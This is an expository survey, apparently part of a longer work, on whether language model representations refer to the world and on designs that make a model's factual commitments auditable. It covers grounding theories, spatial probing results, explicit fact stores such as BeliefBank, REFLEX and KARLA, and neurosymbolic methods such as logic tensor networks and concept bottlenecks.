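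Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face the same difficulty. The symbols in a traditional program are usually arbitrary, whereas embeddings reflect how people use words, so "nurse" and "doctor" get similar vectors. But similarity is only a relation between vectors, and calculations on vectors only produce more numbers. The vector grounding problem is how any of these vectors could refer to something in the world, independently of how people interpret the output.

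Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) makes the best-known sceptical argument, which is that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. It doesn't know that any signal stands for a coconut. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Current models often answer such questions plausibly,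 so Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the islanders might never notice the switch. The octopus's performance then can't settle the disagreement, which is about what meaning requires.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

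### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them as follows (the examples are new):

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The vector for "Peru" and the country |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and representations from perception or movement | "Nurse" and a stored image of a nurse |
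| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words | "Nurse" and "hospital" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are saying | A user and a model establish which Greg they mean |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Peru" and its entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. This includes Harnad's own solution, which links symbols to sensory representations. In a computer, a stored image of a nurse is another list of numbers, and we would still have to explain what makes it an image of a nurse. Logical words may be an exception. The meaning of "and" is arguably just the inferences it allows, so it doesn't need to refer to anything.

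### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the assumption that a model's input is only form. They imagine ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, without saying anything by it. They then imagine that Luke, a student who has read this sentence but knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it as a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

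Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so Luke's beliefs can't make the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Deference to experts can also connect a word to what it refers to, which is why people who can't tell elms from beeches still say something false when they call an elm a beech. A model trained on the sentence Luke read gets the name from the same community. If Luke can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true about him, then the model's isolation from the world doesn't prevent it from referring to Peano either.

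But the model must also count as a member of that community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it doesn't, because borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses the name to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even an implicit intention to use words as others do, since they learn only which tokens go together in training.

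A model starts with the same vector for "bat" whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite this in support of their view, but the argument is weak because later layers add information from the surrounding words. A sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window" is a harder case because its words fit both readings. Researchers could probe a model's activations as it writes this sentence to see whether they match one reading better than the other. If they don't, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right that nothing in the model determines what the sentence means.

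Inherited reference is a good answer to the claim that text is mere form, but it concerns the words a model produces. It doesn't show that any particular activation is about Peru. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) similarly argues that a word's history may explain its connection to a city, but not how the model uses that connection, for instance to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

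### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role, or its relations to other concepts, and that meaning doesn't depend on reference. "Nurse" would mean what it does partly because nurses work in hospitals and care for patients. A model can learn many such relations from text. The view is plausible for concepts such as *justice* and *prime number*, which people can't directly perceive either.

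Since roles are relations among a model's internal states, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can discover what those states mean only by examining them, not from the model's architecture or training data. Probes and interventions therefore matter more on their view than on the view that reference is inherited.

But relations alone may fit more than one interpretation. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses a state work well for abstract concepts but often don't settle what the state represents. Theories based on what a state correlates with work well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two.

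### Feedback about the world

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training has preserved the state because it carries that information. The information can arrive indirectly, as when people visit Peru and write about it, and a model then trains on what they wrote. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is just as indirect.

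A state can be wrong because its history gives it a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate where Lima is can indicate the wrong place.

Training a model to predict text seems to give its states only the function of predicting text. But developers usually train models further on people's judgements of their answers. If judges prefer answers with fewer falsehoods, they will choose the model's answer "Lima is in Peru" over its answer "Lima is in Chile", and training will make the first more probable. Success then depends on where Lima is, so training preserves internal states that help the model get such facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives those states the function of representing the world.

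A weakness of this argument is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all shared a misconception about Lima, training would favour states that matched the misconception. Feedback from actions in the world avoids this problem. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, bodily states and movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot's actions succeed. Attaching a robot arm to an existing language model wouldn't have the same effect, because it wouldn't change the history of the model's states.

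The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that a relatively minor stage of training can't be what creates meaning, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that reference is separate from impressive output, since simple animals can have states that refer to things and a complex system can produce impressive output without such states.

They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be more efficient than memorizing descriptions. Their main example is the Othello model, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, since ordinary text rarely follows rules as strict as a board game's.

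On their account, if an untrained model got exactly the same weights as a trained one by chance, its vectors would refer to nothing because they have no history, even though the two models would behave identically. So no probe could establish reference from activations alone. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, would also deny that a training history is enough. On this view, grounding is something organisms achieve by engaging with a world that matters to them.

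### Comparing vectors with the world

If a model represents how things are arranged in the world, its vectors might have a similar arrangement. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues tested this for positions in space. They gave Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentences state it.

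The geometry is more informative. If the vectors are arranged like space, the directions for "left" and "right" should be opposite. The average activation for "above and left" should also point the same way as the sum of the averages for "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues measured both with cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. They compared the full activations with a reduced space that keeps only the few directions along which the activations vary most. At layer 24, the results were:

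| Prediction | Full activations | Reduced space |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" is opposite to "right" | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| "Above" is opposite to "below" | 0.45 | 0.978 |
| "In front" is opposite to "behind" | 0.11 | 0.995 |
| Combined relations match the sums (average of four) | 0.40 | 0.993 |

In the reduced space, all four combined relations were within 9° of the prediction. Even in a plane, a random direction would come that close only 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But a cosine of 0.40 means only about 16% of a combined vector's squared length lies along the predicted direction. The model's activations seem to contain a small spatial arrangement but mostly encode other things. In a separate test of all three dimensions, scores in the reduced space ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1.

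Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to activations and conclude that the model uses them for its predictions. However, they counted an edit as successful if the output contained the right relation in words, so the result links the vectors to words such as "left", but not yet to the position of any object.

Earlier research found that statistics on which words occur together reflect geography. Text about neighbouring places overlaps, so a model could learn roughly where Peru lies relative to Bolivia without seeing a map.

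In an earlier experiment on colour, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked a language model to make the connection directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how the prompt gave the model a few colour words paired with points in a colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100]. The model then had to give the points for other colours. The correct answers depend on what the colours are like, although the model's input and output are text.

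Other systems connect language models to images. Flamingo, for example, keeps a trained language model's weights fixed and learns a connection between it and an image network. The success of such systems suggests that the text model's vectors already have some structure that can be related to images. As with probes, though, more of that success could be due to the connection itself if the connection is more complex. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify this as sensorimotor grounding, which in their view adds nothing to whatever reference the language model already had.

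### What a match leaves open

Suppose we place four colours on a circle, with red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1), and a model's vectors for the four words lie at the same points. If we rotate the vectors by a quarter turn, "red" lands on yellow, "yellow" on green, "green" on blue and "blue" on red. The distances between the vectors haven't changed, so the two sets of points still match perfectly, but every word is now on the wrong colour.

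One labelled example that ties "red" to red rules out the rotation but still allows a mirror image that swaps yellow and blue. A second example, for "yellow", rules out the mirror image too. The examples in Patel and Pavlick's prompts can do the same, but then the prompt supplies some of the connection between words and colours.

The spatial results have the same limitation. There are 48 ways to assign the six relations to the six directions of ordinary space so that opposites stay opposite. All 48 would pass the tests for opposites and sums equally well, including those in which "above" means left. The researchers' labels determine which assignment we use.

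Real language is less symmetrical than these examples. "Red" is also related to "blood", and "yellow" to "bananas", so rotating the colours alone would disturb other relations. With enough relations, there may be only one way to match the words to things in the world. But even a unique match doesn't guarantee that the words refer to those things, just as a coffee stain could have exactly the same outline as Peru without being a map of it.

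### The same vectors in different surroundings

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that reference can differ even when everything inside two speakers is the same. He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water" and drawn the same inferences from them. But the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the substances people there had used it for. If Putnam is right, relations among concepts can't determine reference on their own.

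Suppose a user in Leeds and a user in Lima each give the same model the text "Greg is a nurse", and each means a different Greg. The activations are identical, but the users' claims are about different men, so one may be true while the other is false.

Chalmers suggests three ways to interpret a system when content depends on its surroundings:

- **Include the surroundings.** The interpreter uses facts about the environment as well as the activations, such as who sent the text and which Greg they know. The difficulty is that we may not know in advance which facts matter, and some of them may be unavailable.
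- **Record only narrow content.** This is the part of a state's content that depends on the system's internal state alone. It would be the same in Leeds and Lima, and Chalmers thinks it may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.
- **Use descriptions where necessary.** The log names the particular Greg if the interpreter knows who he is, and otherwise says something like "the Greg mentioned in this text". For water, Chalmers suggests "the clear liquid around here".

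Chalmers thinks descriptions like "the Greg mentioned in this text" usually lose little explanatory power. An auditor can probably predict the model's next answer with such a description, but to check whether the model is right about Greg's job, the auditor has to find out which Greg it is.

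## Models that keep their facts in an explicit store

Some researchers design systems that keep facts in an explicit store, a readable collection outside the network's weights. Without one, an auditor who wants to find out what a model takes to be true about Greg has to decode its activations or ask it well-chosen questions, and either method can mislead. If the store contains WorksAs(Greg, nurse), with its source and date added, the auditor can read the entry, check it, and change it when Greg becomes a lawyer. But an entry is one of the system's commitments only if the system relies on it. A model with "nurse" in its weights might not use the corrected entry, or might use it to name Greg's job but not to infer whether he can dress a wound.

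Researchers have filled explicit fact stores with a model's own answers, with facts from existing databases, and with facts extracted from the model's training text.

### A memory of the model's own answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a store around a question-answering model called Macaw. They didn't retrain Macaw or add rules to its training loss. The system works as follows:

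1. It asks Macaw a yes/no question, such as whether a swallow has gills. The prompt can include three relevant answers from the store, such as "a swallow is not a fish".
2. It stores the answer as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight, which is Macaw's confidence.
3. After each batch of questions, a constraint solver compares the stored answers with a list of rules, which also have weights. It looks for the labels with the lowest total cost, adding up the weights of all the answers it reverses and all the rules it leaves broken.

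Suppose the store contains "it is a bird" with weight 0.9 and "it has gills" with weight 0.6, and a rule with weight 1.0 states that no bird has gills. The solver has four options:

| It is a bird | It has gills | What this goes against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The rule | 1.0 |
| False | True | The answer about birds | 0.9 |
| True | False | The answer about gills | 0.6 |
| False | False | Both answers | 1.5 |

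The cheapest repair is to drop "it has gills".

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. Macaw alone classified about 98% of the true statements as true, but only 54% of the statements it classified as true were correct. For instance, it classified "a poodle is a bathroom" as true. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, rose from 69.3 to 79.5 when the prompts included relevant stored answers, and to 86.6 when the solver also repaired the store. With the solver, the answers satisfied about 95% of the rules that applied to them, up from about 72%.

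Part of the gain in accuracy came from how the test was labelled. Kassner and colleagues took their 2,612 rules from existing databases and checked many of them by hand. They labelled some statements themselves and used the same rules to infer the labels of others, so an answer that obeyed the rules was likely to count as correct.

### Rules that the model writes itself

REFLEX, the successor to BeliefBank, needs no hand-gathered rules. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had an 11-billion-parameter model generate reasons for each option in a multiple-choice question, then reasons for those reasons. The system queries the model about whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The solver then repairs the resulting graph,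 which has over 350 nodes on average.

In one case, the model accepted both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", and was more confident about spiders. It also accepted that mammals give live birth and that giraffes are mammals. After the repair, the system kept the claim about giraffes and rejected the one about spiders.

| Test | Rules obeyed: model alone | Rules obeyed: REFLEX | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: REFLEX |
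|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose, as we would expect, since the solver's task is to reduce violations. Accuracy hardly changed, so much of BeliefBank's larger gain probably came from its hand-checked rules. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% of the failures involved a missing rule. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system answered a lung instead of the liver because it had no rule that people can live with one lung. Some of the rules it did write were fallacious. In one case, it inferred that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

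The graph faithfully shows how the whole system chooses its answer, because the solver's labels determine that answer, but it doesn't show how the language model inside the system computes anything. Its entries are only stated beliefs, since they come from the model's yes/no answers. REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question, so an auditor has no lasting list of commitments to read.

### A table of facts with learned keys

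Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, connected a store directly to a network's vectors. Their table holds 1.54 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, in the form of triples. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom). To fill the gap in "Charles Darwin was born in ___", the network takes four steps:

1. It computes a query vector from its activations at the gap.
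2. It compares the query with the key for each subject and relation in the table. Each key is a vector computed from learned vectors for the subject and the relation. The best match here should be (Charles Darwin, born in).
3. It retrieves the vectors for the objects listed under that key and combines them into one vector, f.
4. It mixes f with c, the prediction it would have made from the text alone:

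q = λc + (1 − λ)f

Here λ is the network's estimated probability that the table has no relevant fact. The answer is the entity whose vector best matches q.

This network answered 63.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 53.4% for a similar network without the table. To test whether it could use new entries, Verga and colleagues removed every training passage and table entry that linked a question's subject to its answer. Accuracy was then 38.7%. Adding the missing entries to the table, without retraining, raised it to 48.0%.

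Entries that contradicted the training text were much less effective. When Verga and colleagues replaced the right answers in the table with plausible wrong ones, the network gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. It made nearly twice as many errors as with the original facts.

The mixing formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector for the United Kingdom is (1, 0), the vector for France is (0, 1), and someone has changed Darwin's birthplace in the store to France, so f is (0, 1). With λ = 0.3 and a text-based prediction of (1, 0), q is (0.3, 0.7) and the network answers "France". If training has made the text-based prediction stronger, such as (3, 0), q is (0.9, 0.7) and the network answers "United Kingdom", even though it found the new entry.

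### Training a model to look facts up

A model's weights can't override a database entry for a fact they never learned. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues therefore trained language models from scratch to fetch facts from a database instead of memorizing them (*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, 2025).

GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of text, and a smaller model learned from this sample to mark the rest of a large Wikipedia corpus. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, the smaller model inserts a lookup before the date, with Napoleon as the subject, "birth date" as the relation and the date as the result. The marking produced a database of 54.6 million triples.

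**Training.** The model learns to predict the ordinary text and the lookups, but not their results:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over every token except the looked-up values

The model learns to look up the date and then copy it, but this loss does not directly reward recalling the date before the result is returned.

When the model writes a lookup, a program finds the database entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value into the text. If no entry is similar enough, the program inserts "unknown".

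Zhao and colleagues measured the share of facts in generated biographies that were supported by a trusted source. Lookups raised this share from 14.0% to 31.9% for a model with 382 million parameters, close to the 34.0% of Llama-2-7B, which is about eighteen times as large. With the database switched off, the score fell to 12.8%. But on a test of completing factual sentences, the model got 38.5% right without the database, compared with 58.1% with it. Some of the correct answers without the database may be good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights still contain some facts.

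A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the triples with entries that each pair a vector key with a short piece of text. The model uses one of its own activations as the query. A version with 360 million parameters and 240 million entries answered 21.7% of a set of difficult factual questions, which is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. The same model answered 0.5% with its store switched off, and an ordinary model trained on the same text answered 1.3%.

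This design makes the store harder to audit. Anyone can read a value such as "1769", but its key is a list of numbers, so an auditor has to consult the source document to learn what happened in 1769. Every marked passage also gets its own entry, so correcting one fact may mean finding many copies of it.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to query YAGO, an existing general database of 109 million facts. Each of 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that the database doesn't have. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects rose from 23.4% to 80.9%.

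### Changing an entry

The decisive test of a store is to change or delete an entry and see whether the system's answers change with it. Crespin and colleagues took 400 subjects in YAGO and gave each one all the facts of another subject of the same type, as if Paris had London's population, area and location. When they then asked KARLA 1,072 questions, it gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without retraining. Its errors came mainly from looking up the wrong subject or relation.

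An ordinary Qwen3 model given the same altered facts in its prompt followed them 87.3% of the time. The difference was largest for the best-known quarter of the subjects, where KARLA followed the changes 95.6% of the time and the ordinary model 77.8%. A fact the ordinary model learned in training can override the one in its prompt, whereas KARLA's program inserts the new value where the answer belongs.

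Deletion also works well, at least for invented facts. Zhao and colleagues taught a model about 200 fictional authors, then deleted the database entries for 5% of this material. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's behaviour on the deleted material from that of a model that had never learned it, and its other abilities didn't suffer. Feldman and colleagues got a similar result. However, no other training text mentions the fictional authors. Deleting Napoleon's birth date from the store wouldn't remove it from the weights if the model had also learned it from a sentence that the annotator missed.

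When someone edits a fact in the store, its consequences should change too, as with edits to a model's weights. Suppose someone edits one entry to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. A system that finds the tower's country by looking up its city, and then the city's country, will correctly switch to Italy. But if a separate entry places the tower in France, the system may keep using it, because even in a readable store, editing one entry doesn't update the others. Crespin and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by replacing all of a subject's facts at once, and their questions required only one lookup.

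Other researchers have tested whether edited facts carry over to questions that require combining several facts. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) introduces KBEvo and replaces some of the facts in its store with false ones. KBEvo used the altered facts without retraining and did substantially better than Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates facts in a separate learned memory and reports that they also carry over to such questions. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing editing method. Its memory consists of learned vectors, so changing a fact can affect answers that depend on it even when people can't read the entries.

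In BeliefBank, the rules help correct the stored entries. Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the wrong entries, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the person's corrections alone could explain.

### How often the weights win

Many systems put retrieved text into an ordinary model's prompt, and how often the model sticks to its memorized answer depends heavily on that text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier studies. When a 2021 study swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time. When a 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. In another study, models with 50 to 100 passages in the prompt gave memorized answers in fewer than 3.6% of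 cases. KARLA is given only a bare value and a short description, but it does about as well as the models given fluent passages because it was trained to rely on what it looks up.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute, which are the facts that most need updating. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the prompt better than how well known its subject was.

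We wouldn't want a model to accept everything it retrieves, though, because it would then repeat every error in its store. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also reports that on tasks that called for GPT-5.2's own knowledge, plausible but conflicting text cut the model's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

### Turning text into entries

A program that writes the entries is likely to make errors. Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark 60,000 documents, then trained two smaller models to mark billions of words more cheaply. They checked 790 of the resulting annotations, with Claude Opus 5 as the main judge. Each annotation consists of a piece of text, a question it answers and a paraphrase of the answer, and all three parts were right in 76% of those checked. The annotating models missed only 19 of 723 facts, but they often marked too much or too little text, or wrote a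 faulty question.

A curated database such as YAGO avoids most of this work but limits what the system can look up. KARLA needs more training for every new relation, and it relies on its weights when the database has no answer. An auditor can see when this happens because the program records the failed lookup. Gaps are common even for simple questions. Verga and colleagues' table contained the facts needed to answer only 51.3% of the second set of questions they used.

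### What doesn't fit in a triple

Suppose Laura reports that Greg was a nurse until 2020 and is now probably a lawyer. Storing this as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Greg, lawyer) leaves out the dates, the doubt about his current job, and the fact that Laura is the source. Developers can add fields for these, but the fields only help if the system uses them. KARLA doesn't use such fields, and when a query has several answers, it picks one at random.

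General claims with exceptions are another problem. Most birds fly, for example, but penguins don't. BeliefBank can handle this with weights. If "a penguin is a bird" has weight 0.9, "a penguin can fly" is labelled false with weight 0.8, and the rule that birds fly has weight 0.5, the solver breaks the rule because it has the lowest weight. But weak rules can also combine to produce a wrong answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats. Three rules with a weight of 0.4 each are enough to outweigh an answer with a weight of 0.9.

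An auditor who sees only the solver's final labels also can't tell how close a decision was. In REFLEX, the weights define a probability for every combination of labels, proportional to e^(−cost). If we apply this to the bird with gills, the four options in the table have probabilities of 0.24, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.14. The solver picks the third, so the store records "it has gills" as false, even though the first two options, in which it has gills, have a combined probability of 0.50.

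In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) propose joining language models to Cyc, a hand-built collection of facts and rules of thumb with a program that works out what follows from them. They argue that most symbolic systems settle for triples because reasoning with them is fast, and that Cyc can reason quickly in a far more expressive logic. Cyc can also show every step of an argument and the source of each fact. The combined system could derive the Eiffel Tower's country from its city, so correcting the city would also update the country. Lenat and Marcus do not report any tests of their plan. People would still have to write and maintain the rules, and if the language model mistranslated a question into Cyc's logic, Cyc would reason correctly but answer the wrong question.

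## Networks whose states are given a logical meaning

A system that pairs a network with a store of facts has to translate between the two, and it can make mistakes in translation. Some designers avoid this step by giving the network's own vectors or outputs a logical meaning. One output might stand for "this animal is a bird", and training would make it consistent with rules about birds. If the design works, an auditor can read the system's commitments from its outputs without a probe. Researchers call designs that combine networks with logic "neurosymbolic".

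### Training a network to obey rules

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) introduced one of the best-known designs of this kind. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, a later paper with the same title, describe the full version. Each thing the system can talk about, such as a particular swallow, becomes a vector. Each property or relation, such as "is a bird", becomes a function, usually a neural network, that takes vectors and returns a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Simple formulas extend these values to longer statements:

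not a = 1 − a

a and b = ab

a or b = a + b − ab

if a then b = 1 − a + ab

Suppose a network gives "it is a bird" the value 0.9 and "it flies" the value 0.6 for the swallow. The rule "if it is a bird, it flies" then has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the loss is its distance from 1, which is 0.36. Training can reduce this loss by raising the value of "it flies" or lowering the value of "it is a bird". Raising the first by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.09, and lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.04. The loss also includes labelled facts such as "the swallow is a bird", which stop the network from satisfying the rule by giving "it is a bird" a low value.

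To score a rule about all animals, the system combines the rule's values for each one:

value = 1 − (average of (1 − value for each animal)^p)^(1/p)

If the rule has the value 0.64 for the swallow and 1 for two other animals, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 0.88, and p = 2 gives 0.79. Larger values of p move the result closer to the lowest value, 0.64.

A rule about birds is automatically true of anything that isn't a bird, which can make a network look better than it is. In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, a rule's condition is false of one object and true of two others. The conclusion has the values 0.7 and 0.8 for those two, but the rule's average value is 0.83 because the first object counts as 1. Restricting the rule to the objects that meet the condition gives 0.75, but this requires knowing beforehand which objects those are.

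The values don't behave like credences, although they look like them. If "it is a bird" has the value 0.6, then "if it is a bird, it is a bird" has the value 1 − 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.76, even though that statement can't be false. Training on this uninformative rule would push 0.6 towards 1, so the network would become more confident, without any evidence, that the animal was a bird.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe an alternative, the semantic loss, which treats the outputs as probabilities:

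loss = −log(probability that the outputs satisfy the rules)

If the two outputs for the swallow are independent, the probability that it is a bird and doesn't fly is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, the same as before. But the empty rule now holds with probability 1 and has no effect on training. However, the number of combinations to add up can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

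Both methods train a network to follow the rules but don't guarantee that it will do so on new inputs. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines networks with probabilistic logic, also applies the rules when it computes an answer, so it assigns zero probability to any answer that would break them.

### When a network encodes a set of statements

Researchers have put logic into networks in so many ways that it is hard to say what the methods have in common. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, propose a general definition based on interpretations, which assign true or false to every basic statement. These are the possible worlds that Schockaert used to represent formulas. To find out which worlds a network represents:

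1. Choose a mapping from each state of the network to a set of worlds.
2. Run the network until it settles, either in one state or in a repeating cycle.
3. Combine the sets of worlds for the states it settles into. If each state describes a complete situation, take every world that appears in any of the sets. If each state gives only part of the picture, such as the facts about one animal, take only the worlds that appear in all of them.

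The network is a "neural model" of a knowledge base (a set of statements) if this procedure yields at least one world and every statement in the knowledge base is true in all the worlds it yields. It is also a "semantic encoding" if every statement that is true in all those worlds follows from the knowledge base.

For example, suppose that one neuron stands for "Greg is a nurse" and another for "Greg works in a hospital". Each neuron switches on if

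2 − (its own value) − 1.5 × (the other neuron's value)

is at least 0, and otherwise switches off. Wherever this network starts, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Those two worlds are exactly the ones in which the statements are both true or both false, so the network is a semantic encoding of "Greg is a nurse if and only if he works in a hospital". A network that always settled at (1, 1) would be only a neural model of that sentence, because it would also represent Greg as a nurse, which the sentence doesn't imply.

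The definition covers many existing methods:

| Method | How logic enters the network | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for logic programs | Designers set the weights so that each step applies the rules | Exact |
| Hopfield networks, an early design with two-way connections | Stable states are the assignments with the lowest penalty, much as in BeliefBank's solver | Exact if the network always finds the lowest penalty |
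| Graph neural networks and transformers | A logical formula describes the network's yes/no output | Exact |
| Logic tensor networks | Training raises the values of the rules | Approximate |
| Semantic loss | Training raises the probability that the rules hold | Approximate |

The row on transformers relies on a proof that a formula exists for any yes/no question a transformer answers, in a logic that includes "for more than half". This doesn't mean we can already read a language model as logic, because proving that a formula exists doesn't give us a way to find it, and the formula might be far too long to understand.

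The definition leaves out methods that map states to sentences instead of worlds. Smolensky's tensor products also depart from the usual approach.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, a paper from November of that year, apply the definition to ordinary training. A set of labelled photos amounts to a list of statements such as "photo 17 shows a bird", and a network that learns the labels perfectly is a neural model of the list. Usually, many different sets of verdicts about new photos are compatible with the list. Suppose training finds the right set 20% of the time and one that breaks a true rule 50% of the time. If adding the rule simply removes the sets that break it, the chance of finding the right one rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.5), or 40%.

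Real training may not work this way, because an extra term in the loss can change which solutions a network reaches. d'Avila Garcez and Odense offer the calculation as a guide to designing better training methods and report no experiments. They also warn that training a network on data may erase rules that designers had encoded in its weights.

The definition's main weakness is the mapping in the first step. If we could choose any mapping, a network with a single stable state would encode every consistent knowledge base, because we could say the state stands for whichever worlds we liked. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about computation when he said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Odense and d'Avila Garcez mostly consider mappings that give each statement its own neuron, or that use some neurons to identify an object and others to describe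 it. But they have no general test of whether a mapping is appropriate, so a network could satisfy the definition even if its "bird" neuron responded to something other than birds.

### Passing every prediction through named concepts

One way to tie a neuron to birds is to train it on labelled examples. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this for whole sets of concepts, then required the model to base its answer on them. The first part of the model predicts the concepts from an image, and the second part sees only those predictions:

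image → concept values → answer

For X-rays of knees, the concepts included bone spurs and the answer was the severity of arthritis. For photos of birds, the concepts included wing colour and the answer was the species. Accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and the model will use the correction to estimate severity. With an ordinary network and a probe, changing the probe's output would not affect the answer.

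However, the concept values can carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species both have spotted breasts, and the model gives "spotted breast" a value of 0.95 for one and 0.80 for the other. Both values mean "yes", but the second part can distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.9. A reader would think the spots explained the answer, when the model was using some other difference between the birds. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage even when they trained the first part separately, so that the second part's performance did not affect its training.

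Rounding every value to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage. But the model can then distinguish the two species only if another concept on the list separates them, so an incomplete list reduces accuracy.

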